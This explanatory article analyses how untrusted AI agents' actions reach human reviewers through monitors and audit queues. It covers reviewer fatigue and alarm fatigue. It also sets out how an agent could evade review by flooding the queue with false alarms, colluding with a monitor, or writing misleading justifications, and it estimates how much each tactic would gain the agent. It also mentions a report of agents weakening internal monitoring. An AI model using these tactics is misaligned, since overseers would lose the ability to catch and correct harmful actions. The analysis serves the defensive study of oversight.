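# How untrusted AI systems could manipulate the queue of actions awaiting human review

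## How an AI agent's actions reach a human reviewer

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. A company that runs dozens of agents generates far more activity than its staff can read, so a monitor reads each agent's actions first and flags those that may be harmful. The monitor is an automated system, often another AI model. The flagged actions, together with any that the company samples at random, form an audit queue, and people review the queue and decide what to do about each one.

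The review budget is the number of cases that the available people can examine properly in a given period, and it may cover only a small share of the queue. An agent has some influence over how people use that budget, because its behaviour triggers the flags and the case often includes text it wrote. This influence usually matters little, but it matters a good deal if the agent runs on an untrusted model.

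An AI model is untrusted if its developers cannot rule out that it pursues aims they did not intend. Even a model that behaves perfectly is untrusted until somebody has good evidence that it will continue to do so. OpenAI's newest models seem to fit this definition, since the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Good evidence is hard to get partly because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*. A model may also recognise a test and act differently in it, and a rare failure may take prolonged observation to show up.

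### From the agent's command to a person's decision

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent decides to delete a folder of old backups. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a decision is carried out. The agent runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, translates the model's output into a real command and feeds the result back. The harness may also contain an approval checkpoint, where the command waits until somebody permits it. Without a checkpoint, the harness deletes the folder almost as soon as the model decides to delete it.

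What happens next varies between companies. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the version of OpenAI's internal system that the company published on 29 October 2026. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms on harmless actions. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

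In the backup case, the probes might react to the deletion itself. The second model could check whether the employee's request covered backups, and the investigator could look for another copy of the files. A person would review the case only if it still looked bad after these checks, and would start from evidence that software had selected.

OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes leave unflagged, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *OpenAI*. This is a back-check, an independent re-examination of a sample of cases that a monitor or reviewer has already cleared. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the second model, as do the most advanced training runs.

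A flag at any of these stages is weak evidence. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, documentation for outside developers, warns that a flag does not establish that the agent acted contrary to its instructions, and that the monitoring can both miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The person who checks a flag is not always a safety specialist. Inside OpenAI, high-priority alerts go to the security and training teams. NDTV Profit reports that the company does not routinely pass outside customers' flagged cases to its own reviewers; the system can pause a conversation and leave the customer to judge. OpenAI gave its own staff a similar role when it tested a model built for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the session and prompts the user to take a closer look. The user, who is also waiting for the work to be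 finished, can let it continue if the alarm was false.

Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts on around the clock for every kind of work. Alerts can page a responder at any hour only for the most advanced training. For other traffic, they page people during working hours. OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic.

### Approval before an action and audit after it

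A person can review an agent's action before it happens, which is called approval, or check the record afterward, which is called audit. An action that needs approval waits for the reviewer, who can prevent it by refusing. If the employee's company requires approval for deletions, a careful reviewer saves the backups. If the company relies on audit, the same reviewer finds out after the backups are gone, and can then stop the agent, restore whatever is recoverable and change the rules.

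Most of the monitoring described above is audit. OpenAI warns in its documentation that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. It therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The advantage of audit is that agents can keep working while people review what they did. Faster monitoring somewhat narrows the gap between audit and approval in advance. In September 2026, according to NDTV Profit, the monitors flagged a breach in a live training run within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. SecurityBrief New Zealand, reporting on an earlier version of the system, noted that lower latency could eventually allow checks before an action takes place.

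A system can also have a rule for actions that nobody has decided on yet. If it fails closed, it holds an action until someone has reviewed it, even when reviewers are busy. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its more serious alerts, but with a delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, in the August version, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Some critical alerts could pause the work automatically by late October, but Diario TI reports that a general safeguard to pause activity whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert in time is still in development.

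People oversee agents in more ways than approving and auditing their actions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits and planned the task jointly with the agent before it acted, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the results afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the interviewers, so some of these habits may be local to it. The interviews also suggest that human review is not a guarantee, because the developers found agent-written code hard to review and some took passing tests as proof that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight.

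### How much reaches people in practice

Figures published by OpenAI show how small a share of agent activity can reach human reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the company had run a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a piece of work). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI escalated to its safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which the company reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

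That is about seven alerts a day, which two teams can handle comfortably, and fewer than one alert for every 10,000 trajectories. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from internal red-teaming, in which staff provoke misbehaviour to test the system, so unprompted problems were rarer still.

The small number may mean that the agents seldom did anything seriously wrong, or that the monitor missed a lot. As evidence against the second explanation, OpenAI said that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is some reassurance, but employees report only what they notice, and an action that looks innocent to a monitor may look innocent to them too. Estimating how many harmful actions get past the whole system requires cases where the correct decision is already known. One example is the seeded test case, a harmless imitation of a harmful action that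 the organisation places in the queue to measure how often reviewers stop it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, though the October description gives no detection rates.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer count of alerts either. Its more recent post, *How we measure alignment*, discusses what monitoring of internal work can reveal and acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, but gives no totals. The March figures are also out of date in scope, because by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, a much wider group than coding agents.

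### A worked example

A hypothetical organisation runs fifty agents, which together take 100,000 actions a day. Ten of those actions are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Five reviewers each have four effective hours a day for the queue, and each case takes six minutes.

| Quantity | Per day |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged (90% of 10) | 9 |
| Harmless actions flagged (1% of 99,990) | about 1,000 |
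| All flags | about 1,009 |
| Cases that five reviewers can examine | 200 |
| Share of flags examined | 19.8% |
| Real flags among the cases examined, if chosen at random | about 1.8 |

With these error rates, fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's flags is real, because the base rate, the frequency of harmful actions among all actions, is only one in 10,000 here. Harmless actions are so numerous that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful actions caught, even though the monitor catches 90% of those. Each reviewer works through 40 cases a day and meets a real one about every third day. More than eight of the ten harmful actions go unexamined, one because the monitor never flagged it and about seven because nobody reached them. Reviewers will probably also miss some of the real cases they open, since a heavy workload reduces their attention.

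Let *N* be the number of actions, *H* the number that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, *a* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake, and *B* the number of flags reviewers can examine. The monitor raises *F* = *mH* + *a*(*N* − *H*) flags. If reviewers choose flags at random, they examine an expected *mH* × *B*/*F* harmful actions, or *mH* if they can examine every flag.

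By this formula, reducing false alarms would help more than catching every harmful action. A monitor that flagged all ten harmful actions, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise the expected number that reviewers examine from 1.8 to about 2. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.19% would shrink the queue to 200 cases, so reviewers would see all nine harmful actions already being flagged. Hiring more reviewers would also work, but it would take about 25 to read the original queue in full.

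If the system failed closed, holding every flagged action until a person reviewed it, reviewers would still fall behind by some 800 actions a day. Many of the agents' tasks would stall, nearly all of them over harmless actions, and managers would come under pressure to release the backlog unread. Reid and colleagues include this among the hazards of large agent systems, describing it as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

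If the organisation copied OpenAI's random back-check of 5% of unflagged activity, it could learn over months how well the monitor performs, but it would rarely stop a particular harmful action. The sample would add about 4,950 actions a day, nearly 25 times what the organisation's reviewers can read, so another AI model would have to read them. Since the monitor misses only one harmful action a day, the sample would include a missed one about once every twenty days.

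The cheapest fix is to add a second automated stage. If another model reads the 1,009 flags, dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 108 cases remain, roughly eight of them real. Five reviewers can examine them all with time to spare. This is presumably why OpenAI puts several stages between its agents and its staff. However, people then see only what the second model passes on, and the organisation's safety depends on that model dismissing the other 900 or so cases a day honestly and competently.

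### Why a model might try to influence review

An untrusted model could have reason to interfere with review without being hostile to reviewers. If a model has aims that its developers did not intend, a reviewer would stop some of the actions that serve those aims, so anything that makes stopping them less likely also serves the aims. To act on that reason, the model must also know or guess that review exists, be able to affect it, and have aims beyond getting its next answer approved. Words such as "aim" and "deliberate" are used here for patterns of behaviour and their effects, as Reid and colleagues use similar terms, and need not imply an inner life.

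How much a model gains from manipulating the queue depends on its plan. In the worked example, a single harmful action has about an 82% chance of going unexamined without any manipulation, so a model that needs only one could simply take it. A plan that needs ten such actions, any one of which would expose it if examined, has only about a 14% chance of escaping notice for the day. A model therefore gains most from manipulation if its aims take many steps or if it would lose everything by being caught once.

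Nobody has shown that current models have such aims, and OpenAI's empty top severity level is some evidence that they do not. But that evidence comes from monitors, whose reliability is itself in doubt. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a model had an unintended aim or read its instructions overeagerly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company had no satisfying explanation for two such cases in October 2026.

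The chance that review stops a harmful action is the product of three quantities: the chance that the monitor flags it, the share of the queue that people examine, and the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop when they see them (the catch rate). A model could try to lower any of the three.

Flooding means deliberately causing many false alarms so that reviewers miss a harmful action or never reach it. It lowers the share of the queue that people examine, and probably the catch rate too, since tired reviewers make mistakes. The thousand false alarms in the worked example could come from a noisy monitor alone, and on any given day a thousand caused deliberately would look much the same. The pattern over time should differ, because a noisy monitor has no tendency to raise more false alarms when something harmful is under way.

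A colluding monitor recognises misbehaviour but reports it as acceptable, so the case never enters the queue. This requires the monitor to be an untrusted model as well, and companies have a reason to use one. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those built on two of its sister models, although Diario TI notes the company's caveat that it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. If stronger models make better monitors, a company will be tempted to watch its most capable models with others of the same kind. Such pairs are also prone to correlated error, where both models unintentionally miss the same problem because they are alike. A back-check that finds the monitor cleared something harmful cannot by itself show whether the monitor had noticed the harm.

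The third route is through the reviewer. An agent that has to justify its action can lower the catch rate with a persuasive argument for approval, even when the monitor has worked correctly and a person has opened the case. In the example of the backups, the agent might write that the files were duplicates. If that is false because the agent misread a directory listing, it has made an honest mistake, but the backups are still lost. The direction of an agent's errors can help distinguish such mistakes from manipulation. Honest mistakes should sometimes make harmless actions look worse than they are, whereas justifications meant to win approval would err almost entirely in the agent's favour. This test is imperfect, since a model that has learned in training to please its users may lean toward reassurance without any further aim.

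## How workload lowers a reviewer's chance of catching harm

The five reviewers in the worked example open about 1.8 harmful cases a day, and their catch rate determines how many of those they stop. A reviewer who has approved thirty harmless actions in a row will probably read the next one less sceptically than the first.

### Ability and threshold

Psychologists describe decisions of this kind with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from their readiness to give one answer or the other. Suppose each action gives the reviewer an overall impression of danger. Harmful actions look more dangerous on average, but some look routine, and some harmless ones look alarming. The reviewer therefore settles on a threshold, stops any action that looks more dangerous than that, and approves the rest.

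A reviewer with a higher threshold for refusing actions stops fewer harmless ones by mistake but lets more harm through. A reviewer who gets better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, perhaps through clearer information or more skill, can reduce both errors.

In the standard model, impressions of danger follow one bell curve for harmless actions and another of the same width for harmful ones. The reviewer's ability, *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured upward from the midpoint between them. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

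catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

mistaken refusal rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

Anyone who knows both rates can calculate the reviewer's ability to recognise harm and their threshold for saying "stop". The catch rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer with a low catch rate could be unable to recognise harm, or could recognise it fairly well but rarely say "stop".

The best threshold depends on how rare harm is. If harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by *R* to 1, and a miss is *K* times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is *c* = ln(*R*/*K*)/*d′*. In the worked example's queue, *R* is about 111. The table applies the formula to the 200 cases that the reviewers examine each day, assuming an ability *d′* of 2.

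| Cost of a miss compared with a mistaken refusal | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped per day | Mistaken refusals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20 times as high | 56% | 1.0 | 6 |
| 100 times as high | 83% | 1.5 | 29 |

The reviewers in all three rows are equally able. Those in the first row aren't careless, but they approve nine out of ten harmful actions because they know that almost everything in the queue is harmless and they treat a mistaken refusal as being as bad as a missed harm. The organisation presumably wants reviewers to act like those in one of the lower rows. But a mistaken refusal has immediate consequences for the reviewer, such as a stalled job and an annoyed colleague, while a miss may come to light months later or never. Refusing also tends to take longer than approving, because somebody has to explain the decision or investigate. A reviewer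 with a long queue therefore has reasons to start acting like those in the first row.

### Searching for rare targets

Laboratory work on visual search shows that people do shift in this way. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked whether people who screen luggage or mammograms miss targets because targets are so rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

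Later experiments indicate that when targets are rare, observers' thresholds change but their ability stays about the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, thresholds shifted toward answering "no target" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in ability was 0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

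The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always means there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn the outcome. That may include safety teams auditing old records. A reviewer approving an agent's commands one by one may be closer to the laboratory, because when a command runs and nothing breaks, the approval seems justified within seconds.

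Expertise offers limited protection against missing rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session. Case difficulty cannot explain the gap, because the cases were the same, but the special session may also have encouraged the radiologists to concentrate.

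Any particular kind of harm is rarer than harm in general, which makes it harder to catch. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who regularly refuses careless deletions might still approve a damaging action of a kind that has never come up before.

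Some of these misses are slips in responding, such as pressing a key too soon. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people searching for rare targets respond too quickly and can catch many of their mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. Approval prompts that take a single keystroke seem likely to cause the same slips, but a correction helps only if the reviewer makes it before the agent acts.

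### Alarms that are nearly always false

Hospitals had the problem of too many flags long before there were AI agents to supervise. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Four specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud, and judged 88.8% of them false.

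Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to need treatment. A person reviewing AI agents' actions can likewise learn to dismiss flags that are correct but never require action.

Nurses who hear too many alarms become desensitised to them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after a monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Their own study counted alarms but not the real emergencies nurses missed, so it documents the alarm burden better than its effect on how often nurses catch emergencies. Other evidence on nurses' behaviour is mostly descriptive. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*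 notes that nurses respond to excessive alarms by ignoring them or inappropriately turning them off, and *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* puts the time spent on alarms at 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working day.

Analysts in security operations centres, who sort automated alerts about possible network intrusions, also face frequent flags and rare attacks. OpenAI turned off paging for alerts about internal Codex traffic, which suggests that monitoring AI agents can create the same burden. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, and suggests that escalating more actions can make a system less safe.

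### A test with one dangerous command

The most direct measurement for AI agents comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026, the company replaced this default on several plans with auto mode, in which a classifier (another AI model) checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the decision.

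A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

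The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. The 5% figure rests on only six cases, but it suggests that some commands were hard for both people and the classifier, and that a person clicking through prompts would add little to the classifier's protection.

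Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest sign of fatigue in the study. But testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even before fatigue had much time to develop. Habits from earlier work, commands that are hard to read, or the low stakes of a test environment may explain some of that, and shorter sessions would not fix any of these.

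The figures also don't show whether the testers' ability fell or their threshold rose, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands. If the testers began with an ability of 2, a higher threshold alone could account for the fall from 17% to 5%, but mistaken refusals should then have dropped to less than a tenth of their earlier rate. If the testers instead kept refusing harmless commands at the same rate, their ability must have fallen from 2 to about 1.3. The testers' answers to ordinary prompts could help decide between these explanations.

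The result also calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may read more carefully. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation helps people find rare targets in visual search. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether a few testers would catch nearly all such commands or every tester would catch some of them.

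The comparison with the classifier also requires knowing how often it wrongly blocks actions, which the August post does not report for this experiment. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the version tested then wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote there that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who reviewed every action carefully. The experiment in the August post suggests that few people review that way, but it does not measure how well careful reviewers perform.

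### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier post. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most prompts are for safe, routine commands. In the worked example, where about 1% of flags are real, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%. The 97% is worrying mainly because testers also approved most of the commands that everyone agrees were dangerous.

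Many users have stopped reviewing some commands. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. As when nurses silence alarms, the user no longer gets an alert, so the catch rate for the commands these settings cover is zero.

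Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Another model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and the two groups may have differed in their projects or habits because users chose their own mode.

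Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

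*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. They approved the changes in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

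Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code directly, so they cannot rule out that it improved. The drop in comments may not mean that reviewers read less closely, since they would also write fewer comments if they found fewer problems. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that backlogs grew, but it does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

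People can do much better than Anthropic's testers under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants stopped 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. The formulas above, applied to these averages, give an ability of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 0.7, so participants could distinguish the two kinds of action reasonably well but leaned toward approval.

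In that test, more than a third of the actions should have been stopped, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session was short. Any of these could explain why participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The harms were also milder and sometimes debatable. For example, nearly nine in ten participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many users might welcome.

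Yan's other results suggest that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them careful. A second group set rules in advance for which actions they wanted to be asked about, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

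### Automation bias and the loss of skill

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines automation bias as a tendency to trust automated systems too much, especially when they are reliable most of the time. A reviewer who has watched an agent complete fifty tasks correctly has good reason to expect the next one to go well, but may rely on that expectation instead of checking.

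Automation bias can make someone reviewing an audit queue more or less likely to approve an action. Reviewers who trust the agent are more likely to approve its actions. Reviewers who trust the monitor may stop whatever it flags, but they may also ignore everything it has cleared and accept its assessment of how serious a case is. If most of the monitor's flags turn out to be false alarms, reviewers will probably trust its warnings less, but they may still feel reassured when it flags nothing.

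Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They begin with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and follows events less closely, but must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. A developer who delegates most programming to an agent may likewise become slower to notice bad code. Someone who learned to program with agents may never have acquired that skill.

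In signal detection terms, lost skill makes a reviewer less able to tell harmful actions from safe ones, while rare harm and a long queue mainly raise the reviewer's threshold for flagging an action. This matters when choosing a remedy, because a break might restore a tired reviewer's attention but will not teach them to recognise a dangerous database command.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's approvals and measure a product by how often users accept what the product does. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, which later reviewers will find even easier to approve. This can happen without the developer or the model intending it, whenever developers treat every approval as a careful one.

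Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user must keep in mind. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that explanations alone are enough, because people rarely read them closely and they can be wrong. They also argue that better-aligned models could make oversight unnecessary only through advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

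Their position paper has uneven support. Research on automation gives good reason to expect reviewers to become inattentive and fall out of practice, but much of the evidence on AI concerns chatbots and writing assistants. Nobody seems to have measured reviewers' ability before and after a long period of supervising agents. It is therefore plausible that supervising agents erodes this ability, but much less certain than the effect of rare targets.

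### Why people scrutinise plans

The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so general indifference or blind trust cannot fully explain why they approve most individual commands.

Part of the difference is in what each request shows. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user knows what the work is for. A permission prompt usually displays a command and leaves the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script, where the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of them users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt included too little information for an informed choice. Even a rested and conscientious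 reviewer is less able to spot harm from such a prompt.

Plans also arrive less often, and rejecting one disrupts little because the agent has not started, while refusing a command interrupts work the user is waiting for. Users may also have better reasons to reject plans, since a safe plan can still propose the wrong design. The 39% therefore includes many decisions about quality or taste, and is weak evidence of how many dangerous plans users would catch.

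Reading an agent's plan may make people less attentive to the agent's later actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers, some of whom treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. If the agent later departs from the plan, the departure appears in its individual commands, which these developers have less reason to read after approving the plan.

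## False alarms that use up the reviewers' time

The reviewers in the worked example open only about a fifth of the flags, because their monitor wrongly flags about a thousand harmless actions each day. An agent could add to these false alarms by taking harmless actions that look suspicious. If it caused another 1,000 false alarms in a day, the queue would grow from 1,009 flags to 2,009, and the reviewers would still open 200. The chance that they open a flag on a harmful action would fall from about 20% to about 10%.

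The flood of false alarms barely helps an agent that needs only one harmful action to go unexamined, since it raises the chance of that from 82% to 91%. It helps far more when ten harmful actions must all escape examination on the same day, because the chance that they do rises from 14% to 39%. Each further false alarm has less effect, and a second thousand would lower a real flag's chance of being opened only from 10% to about 7%.

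These figures assume that reviewers read as carefully as before and that nobody changes the monitor. A flood can undermine both assumptions.

### Delay, fatigue and the off switch

An organisation that normally keeps up with its queue suffers first from delay. In one version of the worked example, a second model reads the flags first and leaves 108 cases a day for reviewers who have time for 200. If 1,000 extra cases arrived in one day, the reviewers would end it 908 cases behind. A flag that joined the queue that evening would wait four or five working days, and the backlog would take about ten days to clear. The wait may not matter for an old record, but it matters a great deal if deleted files could be restored on the first day but not on the fifth.

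The second model would filter out many of the false alarms before they reached the reviewers. If it dismissed 90% of the new ones, as it does the old ones, 1,000 new false alarms would add only 100 cases to the queue, and reviewers could still open 96% of it. Overwhelming them would take about ten times as many false alarms, unless the new ones were harder for the second model to dismiss.

Flooding can also lower the catch rate for the cases that reviewers do open. Tired reviewers approve more, as Anthropic's testers did after fifty prompts, and hurried reviewers may do the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents. If the worked example's reviewers responded to the flood by cutting their time per case from six minutes to three, they would open 400 flags and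 restore a real flag's chance of being opened to 20%. They would catch more real cases this way only if their catch rate at three minutes were more than half their rate at six.

If the queue stays unmanageable, a manager may raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags fewer actions, which can be sensible. Suppose the monitor gives every action a danger score, and the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of the same shape, like the reviewers' impressions of danger. On an ordinary day without a flood, raising the threshold until the monitor flags only 200 actions would cut the share of harmful actions flagged from 90% to about 76%. But reviewers could then open every flag, so they would see seven or eight of the ten harmful actions instead of about two.

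Raising the threshold is riskier during a flood of deliberate false alarms. If the false alarms score as high as real harm, a threshold that removes most of them also removes most of the real flags. Switching off the monitor, or the one rule that keeps firing, is worse because it loses real flags from every agent, not only the one causing the flood, and the manager may forget to turn it back on.

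### Feints and the operator's attention

Security researchers described this kind of attack before companies had many AI agents to monitor. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a server so many requests that it cannot answer the legitimate ones. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) defines an informational denial-of-service attack, which overloads human attention in the same way. The attacker mixes real attacks with many feints, which take little effort and are meant to set off alerts. The paper gives the example of a nuclear power plant where repeated failed logins occupy the operators while the reactor's temperature slowly changes. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) also lists denial of service among the threats to human oversight, though mainly as an attack on the reviewers' computers and networks.

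Huang and Zhu model an operator who cannot see whether an alert comes from a feint or a real attack. The operator sees only a label showing the alert's source and how critical it appears, and the label is right more often than not. New alerts that arrive during an inspection raise the operator's stress. A little stress improves performance but a lot harms it (the Yerkes–Dodson law), so an overloaded operator gets less done per minute. The operator may also abandon the inspection to look at a newer alert. Each alert ends in one of four ways: the operator dismisses it as a feint, passes it to a senior analyst as real, leaves it half-finished or never opens it.

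The simplest version of the model has an exact solution. Alerts arrive at random at an average rate *β*, a full inspection takes time *d*, and the operator turns to every new alert as soon as it appears. The operator finishes an inspection only if no alert arrives in the meantime, so:

chance of finishing = e^(−*βd*)

A defence can hide the next *m* alerts, so that only the one after them interrupts. The chance of finishing then becomes:

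chance of finishing = e^(−*βd*) × [1 + *βd* + (*βd*)²/2! + … + (*βd*)^*m*/*m*!]

If one alert arrives on average in the time an inspection takes, *βd* is 1 and the operator finishes 37% of inspections. Doubling the number of alerts reduces this to 14%. Hiding the next three alerts each time raises it to 86%, but the operator then looks at only one alert in four as it comes in. (In the full model, a finished inspection can still fail because the operator lacks the skill to recognise the attack.)

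Only the product of *β* and *d* matters in these formulas, so doubling the time it takes to understand each alert does as much damage as doubling the number of alerts. An organisation can therefore defend itself by making alerts quicker to judge as well as by reducing their number.

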